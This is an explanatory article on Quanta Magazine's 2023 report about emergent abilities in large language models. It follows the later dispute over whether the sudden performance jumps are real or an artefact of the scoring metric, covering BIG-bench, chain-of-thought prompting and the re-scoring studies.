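# Quanta's 2023 Report on Unpredictable Abilities in Large Language Models, and the Dispute over Sudden Jumps

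## What the Quanta article reported, and which doubts it contained

Large language models are computer programs that predict text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that the largest models could do things, such as adding three-digit numbers, that smaller models of nearly the same design could not do at all. They called these abilities emergent, but soon disagreed about whether the abilities arise as suddenly as the first graphs suggested. The science journalist Stephen Ornes described the early findings for general readers in *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, published in Quanta Magazine on 16 March 2023.

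Ornes began with a test in which researchers showed a row of emojis to models of different sizes and asked which film it described. The simplest models rambled, one of them about "a man who is a man who is a man". Models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*. The most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first try.

The middle answer is already better than the first, though Ornes did not dwell on this, because it names a film with an obvious link to emojis. Whether a score reflects the improvement depends on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Under a metric that credits only the correct title, the rambling model and the *Emoji Movie* model both score zero.

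### Why researchers expected steady gains

A language model takes in text and estimates what comes next, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It does this with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. According to an introduction by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the network is more likely to produce the desired output. Programmers choose the learning procedure but do not write in rules for addition or facts about apples, so they find out what a finished model can do by trying it.

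A text predictor can do a surprising range of tasks, because people can phrase most tasks as text to be continued. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, gives the example of an unfinished sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". If the model predicts the next words correctly, it has translated the phrase. The emoji puzzle works the same way.

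Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the largest version of Google's PaLM has 540 billion. Such sizes became practical after 2017, when researchers at Google Brain introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage at once, while earlier recurrent networks processed them one by one. "Scale" in this literature means either the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that the two have mostly risen together, so a graph has a similar shape with either on the horizontal axis.

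To isolate the effect of scale, researchers compare models within a family, which are different sizes but built and trained by one developer in nearly the same way. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used five sizes of Google's LaMDA, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, but only three of PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). The largest PaLM is nearly nine times the size of the second largest, with no model in between. Their two scores therefore can't show whether performance rose steadily between those sizes or jumped at some point.

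Researchers did expect bigger models to be better. In 2020 a group at OpenAI found that models improve with scale, and the improvement in predicting text is regular enough that people call it a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore estimate before training how well a larger model would predict text.

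That regularity is a poor guide to performance on any one task. Overall prediction error is an average over many kinds of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny share of it, so a model could go from getting nearly all such sums wrong to getting most of them right without noticeably changing the average. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Abrupt gains on single tasks can therefore coexist with smooth overall progress, but that is no reason to expect them on any particular task.

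The emoji puzzle came from the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, named after Alan Turing's "imitation game", a test in which a computer tries to pass for a human. In 2020 Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research predicted that language models would have transformative effects, but could not tell what those effects would be. They asked other researchers to contribute hard and varied tasks, and about 450 researchers put together 204 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). The organisers were especially interested in abilities that were completely absent in smaller models and then suddenly appeared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes BIG-bench as a key early investigation of emergence and credits it with two indicators, "linearity" and "breakthroughness".

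Ornes reported that performance rose smoothly with model size on some BIG-bench tasks and did not rise at all on others, while about 5% of the tasks showed what the researchers called breakthroughs, meaning rapid, dramatic jumps at some threshold of scale. People had picked the tasks for their difficulty, so that percentage does not measure the share of all abilities that arrive in jumps.

### What the researchers told Quanta

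Dyer mostly expressed astonishment, telling Ornes that he had tried to expect surprises but was still "surprised at the things these models can do." He also said that how to understand "these sharp transitions" is a great research question. He took the sharpness as given and left its cause open, which is roughly the position of the whole article.

Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that no literature he knew of had discussed the possibility that language models could do this sort of thing. He helped compile a list of dozens of emergent behaviours, which is part of the paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As CSET notes, this definition doesn't mention suddenness, but the rest of the paper describes scores that stay near the level of random guessing until a critical scale and then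 rise well above it. It adds that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold, though it says that other researchers contest this.

The term combines two claims, that the jumps are sharp and that nobody can foresee them, and either could be true without the other. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. An ability could also grow gradually and still surprise everyone if nobody had thought to test for it. Ornes's article calls examples of both kinds "unpredictable". The arithmetic results from BIG-bench concern a jump between model sizes. The story of a DeepMind engineer who got ChatGPT to imitate a Linux terminal, and to compute the first ten prime numbers in it, concerns a single model. It is good evidence that users were finding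 abilities nobody had planned, but it doesn't show how abruptly those abilities had arrived.

Yi Tay of Google Brain, who also co-wrote the 2022 list, pointed to recent work suggesting that chain-of-thought prompting changes the scaling curve and so moves the point at which an ability emerges. In this technique, a user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the worked example in the prompt contained only a final answer. When the example spelled out its reasoning, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, which is the correct answer.

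In the researchers' experiments, the technique raised scores only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers also had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to check whether extra computation alone explained the gains. With the dots, models scored about the same as they did with no steps at all.

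These results give mixed support to the idea of a threshold. Writing out steps helps only large models, and the researchers counted this benefit as another emergent ability. But if a different prompt can turn failure into success without changing any of the model's parameters, then the size at which "the ability to solve word problems" appears depends partly on the prompt.

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, then an AI start-up, said researchers do not know how to tell in which applications a capacity for harm will arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably". He was more definite about social bias, saying, "Larger models abruptly become more biased." He was referring to BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must say which of them was not comfortable using the phone.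 Without more information, the right answer is that one cannot tell.

Ganguli offered a counterpoint from his own team's work. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that bias on BBQ grew with model size when they asked only the questions. When they also requested an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes and prompted the model to think about how to give one, the bias score of their 175-billion-parameter model fell by 84%. They reported that the capacity to respond to such requests emerged at 22 billion parameters.

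Ornes also cited the earlier Anthropic paper on predictability and surprise, but the word "abruptly" doesn't fit its main experiment on bias well. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues asked models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task because the harm would be plain. They measured how many times as often a model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, so a fair system would have a ratio of 1. The ratio began to rise at about 12 billion parameters. In the largest model, with 52 billion, it reached 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when the prompt included it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues call this rise smooth. The experiment supports their point that developers may never think to check for such a skill, but it is weak evidence that harms arrive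 in jumps.

### The doubts in the article

Ornes wrote that some unexpected abilities could appear in smaller models, or in models trained on less text, if the data was good enough. Wei, Tay and colleagues reported an example in which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion, performed close to chance. They suggested PaLM's training data and details of its design as possible reasons, and said that testing every difference would take too much computation.

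Ornes also reported that the wording of a question and the format of the answer affected accuracy. When Dyer and his colleagues made the emoji puzzle multiple-choice, accuracy improved more gradually with model size. This result complicates the article's opening example, and Ornes gave it one sentence.

The most explicit doubt came from Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who studies computational models of language. She offered two explanations for emergence. The first, which she said everyone was hoping for, is that a larger model has learned "something fundamentally new and different" that it lacked at a smaller size. The second, which Ornes called less sensational, is that apparent emergence is the end point of an internal statistical process that works through something like chain-of-thought reasoning. In that case, large models may simply learn heuristics that models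 with fewer parameters or poorer data cannot learn.

Pavlick did not choose between her two explanations. Since researchers did not know how the models work inside, she said, "we can't say which of those things is happening." (Researchers have since looked inside some models for the answer, for example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026).) The explanations start from the same scores but differ about what happens in the network. Neither requires the scores to be an artefact of the grading method, so a person could accept the second explanation, which involves heuristics, and still believe that the jumps on the graphs were real.

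Ornes quoted nobody who denied the sudden jumps, though it is easy to remember the article as a debate about whether they happened. In *17th March 2023*, a blog entry from the day after publication, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) took the article as a write-up of how models gain abilities at certain "breakthrough" sizes, with no one entirely sure why.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) responded to the claim of sudden jumps on 28 April, about six weeks after Ornes's article, arguing in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates the apparent jumps. The three Stanford researchers were probably already at work when the article came out, since a footnote in their paper lists the GPT-3 models available to them as of 15 March, the day before. Quanta's second article, in February 2024, did present both sides, with Sanmi Koyejo defending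 the Stanford paper and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic explaining why it had not settled the matter. Readers who remember a debate in the 2023 article may be confusing it with the later one.

But the idea that metrics might be responsible was not new in April 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) acknowledges that the BIG-bench paper had already suggested it. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues had also warned in 2022 that a metric which demands an exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", although they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. The closest Ornes's article comes to that warning is its sentence about multiple-choice emojis.

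## Benchmark results across model sizes: the evidence for sudden jumps

Nearly all of Ornes's evidence for sudden jumps came from one experimental design. Researchers choose a task, such as three-digit addition, and put the same questions to every model in a family. The prompt usually begins with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), and the models get no further training for the task. The researchers then plot each model's score against its size or training computation on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply the size or computation by the same factor. An ability that is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense appears as a line that stays flat at the level of guessing and then turns upward.

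### The curves

Arithmetic is the usual example. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describe GPT-3's curve for adding multi-digit numbers as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with a substantial jump after that. In their 2022 paper on predictability and surprise, Ganguli and colleagues report that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The point on this curve where the ability appears isn't obvious. Wei and Tay treat 13 billion as the end of the flat stretch, while Wei and colleagues, in the longer paper, say three-digit addition emerges at that size.

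Some of the hockey-stick shape comes from the logarithmic axis. The largest GPT-3 has about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest and scored 10 times as high, so accuracy grew a little more slowly than size where the curve looks steepest. The earlier rise, from under 1% to 8%, outpaced the growth in size but is much harder to see on the graph.

This matters more for another example in the same paper, a set of Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues count this as an abrupt gain, but model size and score both roughly doubled, and a score proportional to size would look just as abrupt on these axes.

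The remaining example is DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The family has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so, as with PaLM, we can't tell from the scores whether the rise was sudden.

The scale at which scores jump also differs between model families. Wei and colleagues plot results on a BIG-bench task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score rises from near zero at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's only at 68 billion. The difference remains when scale is measured by training computation. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA took about as much computation to train as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it still scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues accept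 that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

The Word in Context example is more relevant to whether abilities can be predicted than to how suddenly they appear. This benchmark tests whether a model can identify the intended meaning of a word. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when its prompt held one solved example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might explain this. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which doesn't read in both directions, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The developers' explanation was reasonable, but more scale turned out to be enough.

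### Counting the abilities that jump

Published counts of emergent abilities range from about ten to "hundreds". One of the larger ones comes from Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list that extends the tally in the 2022 paper. The counts follow different rules:

| Source | Count | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine, on BIG-bench | about 5% of 204 tasks | a rapid, dramatic jump at some threshold of scale |
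| Wei and colleagues | 67 of 210 BIG-bench tasks | scores near chance up to some scale, then well above it |
| Wei | 137 abilities | the same 67 tasks, plus 51 exam subjects, 7 single tasks and 12 prompting techniques |
| Quanta Magazine, on language models in general | "hundreds" | large models can do the task and smaller ones cannot |

For the second count, Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand. They labelled 58 as smoothly increasing, 67 as emergent and 45 as flat, meaning no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these labels, for instance because the scores were too noisy or got worse with scale. Two co-authors agreed on every emergent label, but Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

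The gap between 32% and 5% is large for one benchmark, partly because a task can rise above chance without a sudden jump. Such a task can satisfy the hand-labelling rule without counting as a breakthrough. The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the BIG-bench organisers found high "breakthroughness" in a task about identifying elements of the periodic table, but Wei and colleagues listed that task as smoothly increasing.

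The number of emergent tasks depends as much on the models tested as on the rule. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 with PaLM. Without PaLM, the emergent share would have been 12%. The emoji film task that opens Ornes's article is one of the 42, so its scores would have looked flat to anyone who tested only GPT-3 and LaMDA.

Three of the PaLM tasks don't fit the definition of an emergent ability well, which is one that small models lack and large ones have. Wei lists them as emerging with the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, but that is the smallest PaLM, so no smaller one had failed at them. They seem to be on the list because GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, including versions many times larger, which is close to the opposite of what the definition describes.

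The count rises from 67 to 137 mostly because of how finely the entries are divided. Wei counts 51 subjects of a single exam, MMLU, separately, from virology to world religions. Of these, 44 emerge together in the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and the next smaller version has 7 billion. Three-digit addition is on the list twice, once under its own name and once within the BIG-bench arithmetic task. Twelve entries are techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, that help only models above some size.

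None of these lists reaches two hundred, so Ornes's "hundreds" overstates the number of documented cases. He defines "emergent" abilities as tasks that big models can complete and smaller ones can't, which doesn't require a sudden jump. The 5% figure is a better guide to how often the BIG-bench organisers saw dramatic jumps.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether certain kinds of task are more likely to be emergent, which would have helped predict emergence, but they found no clear trend. Tasks tagged as analogical reasoning had the highest share of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

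### A formula for breakthroughs

Judging curves by eye invites disagreement, so the BIG-bench organisers also defined a numerical score. Schaeffer and colleagues, who call it the emergence score, restate it as follows. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_N$ be the task scores of the models in a family, in order of size. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

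The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result, and negative if it comes from a smaller one. The numerator is the difference between the best and worst results. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next, calculated with a median so that one huge step among several small ones hardly affects it.

Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60. The total rise is 59. The steps are 1, 1, 1 and 56, and the median of their squares is 1. The breakthrough score is the total rise divided by the square root of that median, which is 59. If the models instead score 1, 16, 31, 46 and 60, the total rise is still 59, but the steps are 15, 15, 15 and 14. The median square is 225 and its root is 15, so the breakthrough score is 59 divided by 15, or about 3.9. A rise in equal steps over five models always gives a breakthrough score of 4, because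 the total rise is four times the size of each step.

The formula measures the shape of a curve, not how good the models become. Five models that score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 6.9 also get 59, though even the best fails more than nine times in ten. The formula also needs enough models. With three, there are only two steps, and the median of two numbers is their average. A flat line followed by a jump then gets about 1.4, while an even climb gets 2. PaLM has three sizes, so the formula could not identify any of the PaLM breakthroughs from PaLM's results alone.

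Identifying a breakthrough also requires a cut-off score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Schaeffer and colleagues required a breakthrough score above 100, and calls this too strict. It proposes that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify, and gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90, which the formula rates at 8.5. That example does little to support the proposal, since 8.5 would fail the lower cut-off too. But the objection to 100 is sound, because the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 60 shows a very clear jump and would still fail.

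### Do larger models abruptly become more biased?

Ganguli told Quanta that larger models abruptly become more biased. His team's February 2023 paper gives this claim some support, mainly through BBQ, one of its three tests. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions covering nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and religion. On questions that leave out the deciding information, the bias score is 1 if all the answers fit a negative stereotype, −1 if they all go against one, and 0 if they lean neither way.

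Ganguli and colleagues gave these questions to eight models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. All had gone through 800 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model using people's judgements of its answers. When the prompt contained only the question, the bias score stayed at or near 0 until models reached 22 billion parameters, and then rose to a maximum of about 0.20. Ganguli and colleagues call this rise abrupt in the paper, as Ganguli does in the interview. Only two of the eight models have more than 22 billion parameters, so the evidence for an abrupt rise comes from two data points.

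A score near 0 doesn't show that the small models were fair, because a model that blames the grandfather and the grandson equally often, with no evidence about either, also gets 0. The paper's appendix reports that larger models gave the correct "unknown" answer more often, even without any instruction to avoid bias. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes on the same questions, but their mistakes leaned more towards stereotypes. Whether that counts as "more biased" depends on whether one cares about how many mistakes a model makes or which way they lean. More RLHF also lowered the bias score, especially in the largest model, so the size of the jump depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

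Neither of the other two tests showed a trend towards more bias with size. On Winogender, which tests the pronouns a model chooses for people in various occupations, the models' choices tracked US employment statistics about equally closely at every size. In a test about admitting students to a law school class, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white applicants alike. A gap appeared abruptly at 52 billion, where the model was about 15% less likely to recommend a Black applicant than an otherwise identical white one, but it was only 3% at 175 billion.

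In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, rises smoothly with model size. BIG-bench includes two versions of the bias benchmark BBQ, and Wei and colleagues labelled neither as emergent. They listed one as smoothly increasing and the other as getting worse with scale. Ganguli's sentence fairly describes one curve from one family of models, but it is too broad as a statement about larger models in general. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) has also since challenged the 22-billion-parameter threshold that his team gave for moral self-correction, the ability to reduce bias on request.

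### What a handful of models can show

The design compares only a few models, and they differ in more than size, a weakness that no choice of task can fix. For example, according to the paper by Wei and colleagues, Google trained the LaMDA model with 29 billion parameters on 132 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), the 68-billion model on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. The jump in arithmetic at 68 billion parameters therefore coincides with a more than twofold increase in training text. GPT-3 is a cleaner case, because OpenAI trained all eight sizes on 300 billion tokens.

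Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models on 14 tasks, including the emoji film task, but used less training computation than either, so something other than scale must explain its lead.

Developers also usually train each size only once because large models are so expensive. A single run can't show how much the score would change with a different random seed, and later experiments found that this variation matters. Small tests add more noise. One task that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, on logical arguments, has just 32 questions. On a test of that length, a model that guessed between two options would score at least 9 percentage points above or below 50% more than a third of the time.

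If researchers examine enough performance curves, some will show jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of multiple comparisons, since BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families that can be combined. Chance is a poor explanation for GPT-3's 80% accuracy on three-digit addition, which is too high to reach by guessing. Chance is a more serious concern for small gains on short multiple-choice tasks.

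Later researchers have had many more models to study. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. They plotted each model's scores against how well it predicts held-out text, rather than against its size. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores variously jumped suddenly, fell, rose and fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. This supports the claim that performance on a given task is hard to predict, and suggests that sudden jumps are only one reason. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes a similar view and adds that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

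Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and found that the same task can have a differently shaped curve in each. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores moved up and down in one study and improved consistently in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, one study seemed to show no trend because its models were too similar in how well they predicted text.

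The largest comparison found no jumps. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually with size on every benchmark, though not always upwards. This is strong evidence against a universal threshold, a size at which models in general acquire some ability, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family. If GPT-3 improves suddenly at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion, a curve that pools many such families will rise gradually even if each one jumps. Sun and Wang's statistical model allows for differences in architecture, but families with the same architecture can still differ in their training data.

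## Re-scoring the same results: does the metric create the jump?

A score near zero can mean that a model has learned nothing about a task, or that it has learned something the metric doesn't count. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by re-scoring the outputs they already have with a different metric. If the jump disappears, the models changed more smoothly than they appeared to in the original graph.

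### What the researchers who reported the jumps had checked

The multiple-choice emoji puzzle that Quanta Magazine reported, in which accuracy rose more gradually, was a rough version of this test because Dyer and his colleagues had changed the question as well as the scoring. A model that can't come up with the title *Finding Nemo* may still pick it out of a list, so the gradual rise could mean that recognising a film develops more gradually than naming one.

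Wei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2022, using six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. Alongside the original scores, they plotted cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model still almost never writes the correct answer, so its exact-match score stays near zero.

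On all six tasks, the loss improved across the smaller models while their scores stayed near chance, so the scores did not capture some of the change in these models. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss also began to fall faster (an "elbow" in the curve) at the model size where the scores rose sharply.

The other three tasks were multiple choice, and their loss curves are harder to interpret. The loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. A model that always puts 99% on one of two options, chosen at random, has an average loss of about 2.3 on the correct option. A model that puts 50% on each has a loss of 0.69, but it is no better at identifying the right answer. Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options eventually separated as models grew, and that scores rose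 substantially at about the size where this happened. Part of the earlier improvement in loss may therefore have come from models becoming less overconfident.

Wei and colleagues also re-scored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provided for them, including some that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But the metrics could still have caused the jumps, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth metric. Schaeffer and colleagues later pointed out that BLEU, a metric common in machine translation, multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences. A perfect three-word answer contains no four-word sequence, so it can score zero. Their simulations show that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another of the metrics used, both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. They did not analyse BLEURT, which Wei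 and colleagues had also used, so their objection weakens the partial-credit result but doesn't refute it.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In April 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion about metrics into a mathematical model. They start from the scaling laws, under which a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For illustration, they write this loss as

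$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose a correct answer has $L$ tokens and that errors in different tokens are independent. Then

$$\text{chance of a fully correct answer} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

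For an answer five tokens long, the two measures give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, but the exact-match score stays close to zero until the third. A small test sharpens the contrast, because a model in the first row would get no answers right on about 78% of 100-question tests, and a researcher would probably conclude that it can't do the task at all. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers had tested too few large models to trace the rise in detail.

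The assumption of independence is false, as they acknowledge, since an early mistake in a sum can cause later ones. The calculation is still a rough guide to how much of a jump the metric could explain. If each answer in GPT-3's three-digit addition consisted of three independent digits, its scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to an accuracy per digit of under 22%, 43% and 93%. The tenfold rise between the two largest models would then be roughly a doubling, which is still a large improvement for one step up in model size.

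### The arithmetic tests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, asking the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. They then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

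They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies. This decline is the most persuasive of the arithmetic results because it tests a prediction of the formula other than the disappearance of the jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* fairly objects that the match is only qualitative, with no statistical test of the fit.

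The evidence for smoothness, like the evidence for jumps, comes from too few model sizes. OpenAI offered only four of the models for public use at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and the 13-billion-parameter model, near which the original accuracy curve turned upward, was not among them. Edit distance could have changed suddenly between the two largest sizes without anyone noticing.

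The survey also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to describe small models as nearly able to add. It is a weaker objection to the argument about jumps, which requires only a count of how many parts of the answer are right.

Wei made a more basic objection in a May 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 plus 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37, so partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. In Wei's view, exact match is the right metric for many tasks because it measures what people want from a model. Changing the metric therefore doesn't make the jump unimportant.

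Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post from December 2023, compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step, so a user who needs the whole chain to be right does see a sudden gain in usefulness.

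Schaeffer and colleagues can accept all of this. Their claim is about what changes inside the sequence of models, and their own equation predicts a steep rise in exact answers. They and Wei disagree partly about which quantity to call an "ability". But the hurdle comparison also gives their view considerable support, because an observer who measured the athlete's height would have predicted the success.

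### Which metrics show jumps

Only the GPT-3 outputs could be generated afresh, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results for other models. If jumps belong to particular abilities, they reasoned, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the organisers' breakthrough score, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, emergence appeared under only four, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the cases. (A news article from Stanford HAI gives the total as 29 metrics, but the paper says 39.)

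The two metrics are exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise. Most of the jumps appear under these two metrics, as the metric explanation predicts. How strongly this supports the explanation depends on what share of all BIG-bench tasks the two metrics score. If that share were 92%, we would expect 92% of the jumps to appear under them even if the metric had no effect.

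The remaining 8% are the cases labelled under the other two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues did not show that any of these jumps would still appear after re-scoring, so they can't be assumed to be genuine. They also did not re-score most of the 92%. The percentages describe where researchers saw jumps, and only comparing metrics on the same task can show whether the metric caused one.

The prominence of multiple choice is compatible with the emoji result, where a multiple-choice format made the jump softer. Multiple choice is more forgiving than asking the model to name a film, which requires it to produce every part of the title, but less forgiving than a metric based on probabilities. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 gets no credit for the improvement, then gets full credit at 0.51.

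A test's overall score jumps when many of its questions cross that line at a similar model size, as happens if they are about equally hard. If some are easy and others hard, they will cross it at different sizes, and the average score will rise gradually. The emoji curve could therefore become more gradual in a format that produces sharp jumps on other tasks.

### Changing the metric on LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump and replaced the original grade with the Brier score. With two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 scores 0.36, and one that gives it 0.6 scores 0.16, so lower is better and even a small improvement changes the score. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score. According to the survey,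 one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a clear jump under the original metric either.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) read the same graphs differently in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, arguing that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the questions. Take a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. If the score adds up the squared errors on all four options, a model that is always certain of A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, though neither has learned anything about the questions. An improvement is therefore evidence of ability only once the score falls below 0.75.

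When Du and colleagues applied this standard to the LaMDA graphs, only the largest model beat guessing. Their reading is uncertain because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier score, but it fits the earlier finding that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on multiple-choice tasks. The smooth part of the LaMDA curves may show models becoming less overconfident before they could tell right answers from wrong ones, in which case the change of metric hid a real threshold.

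### Producing jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the opposite, creating jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric that counted only images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and for some cut-offs the ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly.

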